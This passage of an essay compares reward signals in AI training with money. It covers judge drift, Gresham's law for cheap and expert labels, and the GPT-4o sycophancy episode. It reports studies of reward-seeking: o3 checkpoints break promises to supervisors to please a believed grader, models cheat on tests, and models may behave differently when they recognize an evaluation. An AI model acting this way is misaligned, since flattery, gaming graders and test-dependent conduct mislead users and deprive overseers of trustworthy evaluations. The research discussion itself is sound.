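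The subtraction is valid only if the new judge raises the scores of the live answers by the same average amount as those of the anchors. Suppose it adds one point only to answers with headings. If half of the anchors have headings, their average rises by 0.5. If 80% of the live answers have headings, their average rises by 0.8 without any improvement, so the 0.3 left after the subtraction is also inflation.

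A ceiling can distort the result in the other direction. Suppose the judge now adds a point to every score, but half of the anchors already had the maximum. The anchors' average can then rise by only 0.5. If the live answers were all at least a point below the maximum, leniency alone should have raised their average by 1.0. If it rose by only 0.8, their quality fell by 0.2 on the old scale.

Even without such distortions, 0.3 may be too small to interpret. If the changes for 25 anchors have a standard deviation of 1 point, their average has a standard error of 0.2. A 95% interval for the judge's effect then runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the remainder could be between −0.1 and 0.7.

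Rescoring the March answers with the September judge is often better than using the subtraction, ideally with both sets answering the same prompts. Even rescoring would not help in the headings example if the September answers contain more headings.

### How anchors go wrong

Anchors can misstate a shift even when the developer chooses them carefully. Zhang and Yang's anchors overstated Gemma's shift, giving 0.30 standard deviations compared with 0.11 on the wider pool. They understated the shift for the GPT upgrade, giving 0.45 compared with 0.73. Zhang and Yang deliberately included clearly clean and clearly flawed proposals, which makes a collapse easier to detect but the set less typical. A set also becomes less representative as the policy learns to write new kinds of answers.

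Anchors and their labels can also leak into a new judge's training data, even though the policy cannot change the stored answers. The judge could then score the anchors correctly and still misjudge everything else. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 recognized 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for its predecessor. The difference between versions was somewhat larger on recognized proposals, but those were also older and better rated, so recognition may not be the cause. Sunkavalli gave each judge the first 150 words of some essays and found no suspiciously accurate continuations, but this test can miss memorization that isn't verbatim.

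A developer can cause a similar problem without any leak by rewriting a new judge's instructions until its anchor scores match the old judge's. The match is then little evidence that the two judges agree on other examples. A second set of anchors that the developer does not use for tuning would be a fairer check.

Finally, the human labels may go out of date, as in the earlier example of users who come to prefer short answers. If the developer updates the judge to match, Li's method will correctly detect the change, but restoring the old judge would make the scores a worse guide to what people want. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time.

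### Discounting old preferences

Some training methods treat change in the opposite way and assume that recent feedback is more accurate. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, modify direct preference optimization so that older comparisons count for less. Each comparison's contribution to the loss gets the weight

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $t$ is the time of the comparison, $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. Suppose preferences change at step 81 of 100 and each step has the same amount of data. The old comparisons are then 80% of the data but have only 35% of the total weight.

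In their experiments, discounting old data improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points over ordinary training when preferences had changed recently and the change affected most comparisons. It made little difference when preferences were stable. But discounting uses old data less efficiently. Their theoretical error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, while the usual bound for stable preferences shrinks with the square root, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4.

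Son and colleagues' simulation of changing preferences shows why discounting older labels conflicts with anchoring. In one experiment, a reward model called PairRM labelled the early comparisons and another, ArmoRM, labelled the later ones. They then tested the trained model against ArmoRM's labels. Their "preference drift" was therefore a change of judge, and the method succeeded by discounting the old judge's labels. If a developer had replaced a sound judge with a debased one, the method would have adapted just as quickly. An anchor set would have flagged the replacement, but it would also flag a change that correctly followed people's wishes.

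A KL penalty does not settle the matter, because the starting model may itself reflect old preferences and the penalty leaves the reward unchanged.

It is hard to tell whether people have really changed their minds. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons and included the same six cases twice. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated cases 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

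Over time, some participants based their choices on fewer features of the patients. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore the change if they were tired, but would prefer the later answers if they had worked out what mattered. Keswani and colleagues argue that researchers usually cannot tell which happened from the choices alone and should also ask people for their reasons. Giving recent answers more weight makes sense when people have changed their minds after consideration, but it only discards data when their answers vary at random.

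*PEARL* (2026) studies selective forgetting when only some users' preferences drift. In one simulation, three quarters of the users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds of training and then kept the new ones. All the methods tested got much worse during the change. By the tenth round, the paper's method led a greedy one by 3.6 points because it had kept exploring while preferences were changing.

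A developer can use anchors and still follow real changes by asking people to relabel some of the anchors. The developer keeps the old labels, so it can compare how people's labels have changed with how the judge's scores have changed.

| Judge's scores for the anchors | People's new labels | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither has changed | Keep both |
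| Changed | Unchanged | The judge has drifted | Recalibrate, rescore or reject the judge |
| Unchanged | Changed | The judge is out of date | Update the judge and discount old preferences |
| Changed | Changed | The judge may have followed people's wishes | Compare the changes item by item |

If the raters have become more lenient, as employers did on the freelancing website, the new labels are unreliable. Asking raters to compare pairs of anchors instead of rating each one avoids this problem.

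## Gresham's law and the mixing of cheap and costly feedback

Expert labels are expensive, so developers often train on a few of them together with many cheap ones from AI judges or users' clicks. A label here usually records which of two answers is better. Economists have long studied a similar mixture of good and bad coins in circulation, and have argued about which coins people will spend.

### Bad money and good

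Suppose a buyer has two shillings, one with 10 grams of silver and one with 5, and the seller must accept either as a shilling. The buyer will spend the coin with less silver and hoard, melt or export the other. If everyone does this, only the coins with less silver stay in use. This is Gresham's law, usually stated as "bad money drives out good". An economist named it in 1858 after Sir Thomas Gresham, who had told Elizabeth I three centuries earlier that the Great Debasement had driven England's fine gold abroad.

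The law holds only if both coins count for the same amount. Selgin, in *Gresham's Law*, attributes this to legal penalties. In Tudor England, people who refused the king's coins at their official value risked fines or prison. Selgin describes the result as a prisoners' dilemma, in which people who each act in their own interest all end up worse off. Sellers expect weak coins and set their prices accordingly, so a buyer who pays with the 10-gram shilling gives away 5 grams of silver.

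Without such penalties, good money can displace bad money. After the California gold rush, private mints struck gold coins that nobody had to accept, and the mints with the most reliable coins captured the market.

### A law or a fallacy?

In *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy* (1983; journal version 1986), Rolnick and Weber argued that Gresham's law does not deserve to be called a law. People can accept a better coin at more than its face value, but for a small coin, working out the premium costs more than it saves. Rolnick and Weber therefore predicted that undervalued small coins would tend to disappear while large ones circulated at a premium. One of their cases was California in the 1860s, where gold remained the standard and people accepted federal paper dollars at a discount.

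Rolnick and Weber also objected that the usual explanation requires someone to exchange good money for bad at the official rate, and traders would soon ruin anyone who did. Selgin (1996), in *Salvaging Gresham's Law*, replied that no such exchange is needed if the law punishes people who treat the two kinds of money differently. He did not count California as an exception, because its authorities refused to enforce the federal law. He added that Rolnick and Weber's cases involve paper money or two metals, whereas the original claim was about debased coins.

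The two sides disagree about why people treat unequal coins as equal, but on both accounts bad money drives out good only when people treat them that way. The economic historian Li (2025) tested this on England in *After the debasement (1544-51)*. By 1559, up to 36.5% of the fine silver coins issued at the end of Edward VI's reign had disappeared, but only about 4% of those issued under Mary. These figures are rough, since mint accounts survive for only 30 months of the period. Exchange rates between London and Antwerp suggest that merchants, who could tell coins apart, kept settling debts in the better ones.

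Telling coins apart was expensive for most other people. A balance and a set of weights cost 37 to 54 pence, or five to eight days' wages for a master mason. When Elizabeth's government replaced the base coins, it sent officers to the counties to stamp a portcullis on the better ones and a greyhound on the worst, so that people could tell them apart without weighing them.

### The debasement puzzle

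People took large amounts of silver to the mint during debasements, although a debasement gives them no new reason to do so if they value coins by weight. Rolnick, Velde and Weber (1996) called this the debasement puzzle. *The Debasement Puzzle, Gresham's Law, and a Theory of Coinage* (Jin and Zhu, 2014) cites their figure of a 2.8-fold rise in minting during England's Great Debasement.

Munro answers that people accepted coins by count. In 1428 the Duke of Burgundy reduced the silver in a Flemish coin, the double groot, by about 12%. Merchants had been getting 127 of these coins for each marc (a standard weight) of silver they brought in, and now they got 144. The coins they received contained 93.4% of their silver both before and after the change, but having 13% more coins was a real gain if they spent them before prices rose.

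Rolnick, Velde and Weber object that if coins had passed by count, people would have brought in far more of their old coins than they did. But Munro points out that by 1418 the Flemish penny contained only 22% as much silver as in 1300, and people still treated it as a penny. Jin and Zhu offer another explanation, that heavy and light coins serve as different denominations. Light coins are handy for small purchases, and heavy ones save people from carrying many coins. In their model, minting surges after a debasement, and old and new coins circulate together for years.

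### Could cheap labels drive out costly ones?

Applied to training, the argument would have four premises:

1. Training gives every label the same weight, whoever supplied it.
2. Some labels cost much less than others.
3. The cheap labels are less closely tied to quality.
4. Developers try to get as many labels as possible for their money.

If all four conditions hold, the mix shifts towards cheap labels. A reward model trained on that mix would be debased, because its scores would depend less on quality.

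The standard losses for reward models and for direct preference optimization (DPO) weight all comparisons equally, regardless of who made them. But no law requires this, and giving expert labels ten times the weight is technically easy. Rolnick and Weber's explanation fits better here than Selgin's, because the main obstacle is finding out how much each label is worth.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) estimates that a human comparison costs $1.30, while an AI-generated one costs about 1 cent for general helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization. The human figure comes from crowdworkers' pay on an earlier project, so experts would presumably cost more, while users' clicks cost almost nothing.

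Whether cheap labels are worse than costly ones depends on the task and on who supplies the costly ones. If the cheap labels are just as good, Gresham's law does not apply. Selgin makes this point about banknotes that people could exchange for gold at any time. The notes replaced gold coins because they were cheaper and people considered them equally good.

The weakest premise is that developers buy labels by count. A developer that buys bad labels ends up with a worse model, whereas a Tudor shopper could pass a bad coin on to someone else. Developers might still buy bad labels by mistake, or because they judge contractors by the number of labels delivered, though this is speculation.

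Expert labels stay in a dataset when cheap ones are added, whereas good coins disappeared from circulation. The cheap labels have more influence on training because there are more of them. Only purchases of new expert labels can fall in the way Gresham's law describes.

### One thousand expert labels and nine thousand cheap ones

Suppose a developer has 1,000 expert labels and 9,000 cheap ones, each recording which of two answers the labeller preferred. The better answer is more polished in 80% of the pairs and less polished in the other 20%. Experts pick the better answer 90% of the time in both kinds of pair. The cheap labellers pick it 80% of the time when it is more polished and 30% of the time when it is less polished.

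The trap pairs have 200 expert labels and 1,800 cheap ones. Of these, 180 expert labels and 540 cheap labels favour the better answer. If all labels count equally, the better answer gets 720 of 2,000 votes, or 36%. A reward model fitted to these votes scores the worse answer about 0.58 points higher.

The developer could instead weight the labels by reliability. Overall, the cheap labels are right 70% of the time, which is 20 percentage points better than a coin toss. The expert labels are 40 points better, so each cheap label counts half as much as an expert label. This weighting is not enough to correct the trap pairs. To correct those, the developer has to measure reliability separately for each kind of pair, as in the last row of the table. Each cheap label then counts three quarters as much as an expert label in ordinary pairs and not at all in traps.

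| Weighting | Votes for the better answer, ordinary pairs | Votes for the better answer, trap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All labels equal | 81% | 36% |
| Cheap labels count half | 82% | 41% |
| Reliability measured for each kind of pair | 81% | 90% |

Weighting by average reliability is like weighing a sack of coins and assuming they are all equally pure. It works if the cheap labellers' mistakes are random, but here these labellers err by favouring polished answers.

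### Taking labels by weight

In practice a developer may not know which pairs are traps. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, avoid this problem by having the AI judge also label the pairs that people have labelled. In simplified form, their corrected training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{AI}}(\text{AI-labelled pairs}) - \big[L_{\text{AI}}(\text{human-labelled pairs}) - L_{\text{human}}(\text{human-labelled pairs})\big]$$

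The term in brackets estimates how much the loss changes when AI labels replace human ones, and the formula subtracts that change. In the trap pairs above, the cheap labels favour the better answer 30% of the time and the expert labels 90%, so the correction adds the missing 60 percentage points. If the human-labelled answers come from a different model, the method also reweights them to resemble the AI-labelled ones.

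The correction is only as good as the human labels, and it becomes noisy if the AI judge often disagrees with them. In that case, using the human labels alone can work better. In tests on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, Xia and colleagues' methods outperformed simply mixing human and AI labels. They came close to training on all the clean labels available, though some of those labels came from models used in place of people. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators. Its improvement over training on uncorrected AI labels was largest when those labels were furthest from human preferences.

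Users' clicks need a different method, because each user asks different questions and nobody else labels the same answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, user $j$ does so with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

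where $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If $\mu$ is 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time over many comparisons has an attentiveness of about 0.5. The developer then trains only on labels from users above some threshold.

Clicks alone cannot determine both $\mu$ and how attentive the user is. A fully attentive user with $\mu = 0.6$ and a mostly careless user with $\mu = 1$ can both produce the same 60%. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ from a few dozen expert labels. Even then, the method detects carelessness but not bias. If the stronger model also flatters people more, a user who always rewards flattery will look attentive.

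Another approach is to send people only the labels that the AI probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first has a language model label everything and trains a reward model on the result. It then looks for pairs in which the reward model scores the answer labeled better only slightly higher than the other, or lower. People relabel many of these pairs, the method automatically reverses the labels that conflict most with the reward model's scores, and the process repeats. On two standard datasets, the method matched the accuracy of full human annotation with 6 to 7% of the human work.

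This method finds labels that conflict with the general pattern. If the AI consistently rates polished responses higher, the reward model will learn that preference, and labels that follow it will look reliable. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a small sample of the labels that look most reliable.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps human and AI labels in separate pools, called gold and silver. Before labeling a new pair, an AI judge receives similar pairs with human labels. People and models compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time, because the developers considered it impractical to hold both groups to a shared scoring standard, the equivalent of a common unit of account.

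### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI-generated data at equal cost. For $1,000, a developer can buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI-generated ones on helpfulness. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data and had another AI model compare the models' answers with reference answers.

At every budget where both were tried, the AI-generated data did as well as the human data or better. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and further spending added little or even did harm. The best human dataset overtook the AI-generated data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, and human data never caught up on summarization.

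The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the datasets also contain different answers. The AI-generated answers came from a fairly recent model, and training begins by imitating the preferred answers, so better writing may account for part of the advantage. The AI evaluator might also favour the same kinds of answers as the AI labeller. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, however, its choices matched those of two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time.

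Human labels also varied in quality. One dataset infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Those votes also reflect humour and how many people saw a comment. Human feedback does not guarantee good labels, so developers need to test costly labels as well as cheap ones.

Mixing the two kinds of data usually gave worse results than the better kind alone. On a $13,000 summarization budget, Llama-3.1-8B won 52 to 56% of comparisons after training on various mixtures, while its best results were 59% with human data alone and 72% with AI-generated data alone. Spending 5% of that budget on AI-generated data would buy about 33,500 AI-generated comparisons, several times as many as the model had needed for most of its improvement. The costly human data probably diluted the cheap AI-generated data here, the reverse of what the Gresham argument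 predicts.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down.

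OpenAI believed that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had until then kept sycophancy under control. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish the signals' weights or an experiment that isolated the effect of the votes. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

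Changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the votes have 20% of the total weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change that favours agreeable answers has the same effect as adding another 20%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the main signal's scores have not changed.

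This case fits dilution better than Gresham's law. OpenAI added other signals to the main one, much as a mint adds copper to silver, and its account does not suggest that it removed the main signal or bought fewer costly labels. OpenAI also chose the weights itself, so it did not have to accept the votes at a fixed rate.

OpenAI's decision to release the update is closer to Gresham's law. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users had gone well, and OpenAI gave priority to the trial. It measures success in its trials partly by users' thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of feedback it had added to training. If users' votes rewarded flattery in training, they probably would in the trial too.

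OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and promised to add one. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, which allows expert testers' concerns to outweigh users' thumbs-up votes.

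## Objections to comparing reward with money

Gresham's law applies only partly to AI training, because developers can choose how much each label counts. Other objections apply to the whole comparison between reward and money.

### Nobody spends reward points

Much of monetary economics is about how much money people hold and how fast they spend it. The quantity theory of money starts from the equation

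$$MV = PY$$

where $M$ is the amount of money, $V$ is how often each pound changes hands in a year, $P$ is the average price and $Y$ is the quantity of goods sold. If £100 changes hands five times a year, it pays for 250 loaves at £2 each. If the amount of money doubles, and people spend it just as fast on the same number of loaves, a loaf costs £4.

Nothing in training corresponds to the money supply $M$ or its velocity $V$. The score goes to the training algorithm, which uses it to adjust the model's weights, hence the title of the essay *Models don't get reward*. Group-relative scoring slightly resembles a fixed money supply, since the advantages in each group add up to zero and one answer's advantage can rise only if another's falls. But advantages don't carry over from one group to the next.

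This objection is correct, so the comparison can apply only to money as a unit of account, a function that can exist separately from money's other functions. For centuries England had no pound coin, and people kept accounts in pounds but paid in pennies. A unit can also lose its meaning for reasons unrelated to how much of it exists. The definitions of inflation, compression and debasement used for scores involve only scores and quality, so they don't need a money supply.

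Some ideas from economics don't apply to reward signals. A central bank can slow inflation by raising interest rates, but a developer has no similar way to make a lenient judge stricter. Lowering all scores equally would only shift the scale.

### Does a model want its reward?

People hoard and counterfeit money because they want it, but in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that training a model with rewards doesn't necessarily make it want reward.

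Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Because these processes concern trash rather than the button, the robot has no obvious reason to seize the button if it later learns what the button does. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would reinforce its own button-pressing, and it would then put less trash in the bin.

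Turner argues that selecting for models that get a lot of reward need not produce models that seek reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people whose overriding goal is to pass on their genes. Selection also favours models that seek anything that reliably accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red one, training favours a robot that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward.

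In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replies that a model that understands its situation can choose the actions it expects to bring reward, and that this will tend to beat trying to complete the task. The advantage appears wherever the score is wrong. If a coding test contains a mistake, a model that tries to write correct code fails it, while a model that predicts what the test checks can pass. Steven Byrnes, also commenting, suggests the weaker claim that a model "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward.

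Turner's essay concerns simple policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. A reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that even these methods can produce a model that plans ahead to get reward. Language models also start reinforcement learning with some knowledge of rewards and graders from the text they were trained on. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not yet analysed how this earlier training changes his argument.

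*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on whether models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

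The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, copies saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In related tests of coding style, the models' tendency to side with the grader also grew during training. Their preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

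These results support Christiano's prediction, but they do not show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values the grader's approval in itself, wants to avoid modification, or has some other reason. Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" is stricter because it requires a model to reliably prefer reward without a finished task to a finished task without reward. In one o3 transcript that comes close to this, a user asked for an odd number, a stray note indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But the researchers hand-picked this example, so it does not show how reliably the model makes that choice.

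Cheating also doesn't prove that a model is seeking reward. The same team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as "skip". It could do this out of habit, without thinking about the grader. However, cheating and reward-seeking do seem to be related. After training that taught the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat, its average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

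The table shows what would remain of the comparison if Turner is right and models do not want reward.

| Part of the comparison | If models do not want reward |
|---|---|
| Scores inflate, bunch up or depend less on quality | Unaffected, since this concerns only scores and answers |
| The policy learns to write overrated answers | Unaffected, since selection is enough |
| The model counterfeits reward by tampering with the score | Possible by accident, after which training would reinforce it, but not as a plan to get reward |
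| The model hoards reward | Fails, and there would be nothing to hoard anyway |

### Expectations and the Lucas critique

Monetary inflation depends partly on what people expect. If workers expect prices to rise by 5%, they ask for 5% more pay, and firms raise prices to cover it. Reward scores don't spiral this way, because the model being trained cannot demand more points for the same answer. But expectations can also change how people respond to an economic policy, and this may have a parallel in training.

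In the decades after the Second World War, some economists concluded from the Phillips curve that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that past data could not support this conclusion.

In his example, sellers see the price of their own product but not prices in general. A baker who can sell bread for more than expected does not know whether people want more bread or whether all prices have gone up. The baker guesses that it is partly the former and bakes more. Across the economy, output differs from its normal level by

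$$y = k\,(\text{actual inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

where $k$ measures how strongly sellers respond. Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%, so that everyone expects 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is then 1% above normal. A statistician who looks at many such years will find that each extra point of inflation comes with half a percent more output.

If the government now aims for 4% inflation every year, output rises at first. Once sellers expect 4%, the formula gives 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0, and output returns to normal while inflation stays at 4%. The statistician's data were correct, but they came from a period when 4% was a surprise.

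$k$ can also change, because it is proportional to $\tau^2/(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of price changes specific to one product and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. If general prices then become more erratic and $\sigma^2$ triples, it falls to one quarter, because sellers learn that they can usually infer little about their own product from a higher price.

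Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when they learn about the new policy. This can happen even if the relationship produced accurate forecasts under the old policy. The change can also be immediate. If the government announces a temporary income tax, people draw on savings to keep up their spending, so the share of after-tax income they spend rises.

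When a developer replaces the judge in ordinary training, the updates change and the policy's behaviour gradually follows. If the policy has no beliefs about the judge, it behaves the same way until those updates arrive. The Lucas critique applies only if behaviour depends on what the model believes about the scoring, as it did for the late o3 checkpoint. A developer who saw that checkpoint break 9% of its promises and took this as a fixed trait would have been wrong by 78 percentage points once its beliefs about the grader changed.

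The same problem may affect safety tests if models recognize them and behave differently. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognizing tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived in tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, but that Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognized it was being tested.

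Other evidence is mixed. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem changed how safely models behaved by altering their internal activity to make them more or less aware of being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test.

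These findings can be consistent with the o3 results. A model can know that it is being tested without knowing which answer will score well. If one model thinks the grader rewards honesty and another thinks it rewards finishing the task, both may recognize the test and do opposite things. A model can also act on a belief that it never states, so what it says about tests is an incomplete guide to what it believes.

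The Lucas critique therefore seems to apply to some models, but it is harder to use for predictions than in economics. Lucas assumes that people make the best decisions they can, and his forecasts work only if people also know the policy. A language model may be wrong about whether anyone is grading it or what the grader rewards. Lucas advised policy makers to take citizens "into their confidence". A developer who followed this advice would explain the scoring rule to the model, which could help a reward-seeking model exploit the rule's flaws.

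The judge is usually a language model too, so in principle it could recognize an anchor set as an audit and score its answers more carefully than ordinary ones. This is speculative, and Li's method of mixing anchors into the judge's normal work would make it less likely.

### Quality has no market price

Nobody can look up the quality of an answer the way a statistician can look up the price of a loaf of bread. People may also disagree about which of two answers is better. If so, it is unclear whether an answer has a "real value" from which its score could drift.

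The philosopher Sven Neth examines how much one has to assume about value to say that a measure has failed. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes three ways a measure can stand in for something else. It can leave out some of what matters, as when someone judges their health by counting steps. It can include everything that matters but weight it wrongly. Or it can track something that has no value in itself but tends to occur alongside something that does.

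Neth's main example is of the first kind. Suppose two things matter, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and the value of a situation is $x + y$. Neither can be negative, and limited resources mean that $2^x + 2^y$ cannot exceed 20. The best situation has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness and maximizes it ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total from 6 if they started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 if they started with 2 of each, so maximizing a poor measure can still be an improvement.

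The example uses numbers for value, but Neth shows that the argument does not need them. Maximizing the measure eventually makes things worse if the starting point has some of a neglected good and every achievable situation with as little of that good as possible is worse than the starting point. The argument requires only judgements that one situation is better than another, and some pairs of situations may be impossible to rank.

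Detecting different kinds of drift requires different amounts of agreement about quality. To detect score inflation, a developer can score the same answer twice. Nobody has to decide how good the answer is, because the text hasn't changed and so its quality is the same by any fixed standard. Detecting debasement requires agreement that some answers are better than others. Claims about amounts, such as that half of a rise in scores reflects better answers, require the most agreement because they need a numerical scale for quality.

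Suppose one group of users prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and both think answer C is worse than either. If a new judge ranks C first, both groups will agree that the scores have become less reliable. If it only swaps A and B, the groups have no shared standard for calling the change debasement, and one of them will call it a correction.

Voting does not always resolve disagreements between users. With three answers and three users, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so no ranking can agree with all three majorities. The developer has to choose whose standard to use, and should state that choice when reporting debasement.

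Price indices involve a similar choice. In the earlier example, the household's fixed basket of bread and chicken became 25% more expensive. Someone who bought only bread would have faced 10% inflation, and someone who bought only chicken 40%. Real wages therefore also depend on whose basket the statistician uses.

The comparison with money is still weaker here than for most of the other objections. Two shoppers who disagree about what to buy can agree on what a loaf costs, but people who rate answers may disagree even on the score for a single answer. A developer therefore has to construct the equivalent of the price list as well as the basket.

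### Is this just Goodhart's law?

One objection is that Goodhart's law already covers all of these problems, so the comparison with money adds only vocabulary. But the law does not predict whether scores will rise, cluster or change order once training optimizes for them. It also does not cover drift in scores that nobody is optimizing. Scores shifted when Zhang and Yang replaced their judges, even though nobody was training a model against those scores.

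Comparing reward with money adds the idea that the level of scores can drift separately from their content, just as a coin can lose silver and keep its face value. This distinction would be unhelpful if, across many changes of judge, the shift in the average score reliably predicted how much the ranking changed, because a developer would then need to track only the average. Zhang and Yang's tests suggest that it does not. The Qwen upgrade moved the average more than the Gemma upgrade did, but the Gemma upgrade changed the ranking much more. However, this evidence covers only two upgrades, and researchers who study questionnaires drew the same distinction without any reference to money.

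The economics of ratings also suggests that raters are more likely to be lenient when giving a low score has bad consequences for them, which doesn't follow from Goodhart's law. Researchers could test this by having two groups rescore the same fixed answers for a year, one anonymously and the other facing complaints about low scores. If both groups became lenient at the same rate, this explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete. The evidence from the freelancing website is mixed, and nobody seems to have run such a test with paid raters of AI answers.

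Gresham's law draws attention to how much weight bad labels get relative to good ones. Equal weights should make a reward model worse on cases where the cheap labels share a bias, as in the earlier example of trap pairs, and weights measured for each kind of case should prevent this. The prediction would be wrong if reward models trained with equal weights did as well on those cases as models trained with measured weights. Xia and colleagues found that correcting AI labels with human ones worked better than simply mixing the two, which favours the prediction.

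Banerjee and colleagues' finding that cheap AI-generated data often beat human data does not contradict the case for giving unequally reliable labels unequal weights, because it concerns which labels were better, not how to weight them. But a statistician could have recommended such weights without knowing Gresham's law. The comparison with money adds a question about incentives, which is whether the people who buy the labels have a reason to treat bad ones as good. One could test this by comparing contractors paid per label with contractors paid for accuracy on hidden checks. If the share of poor labels were the same under both contracts, the monetary explanation would add nothing to the statistical one.
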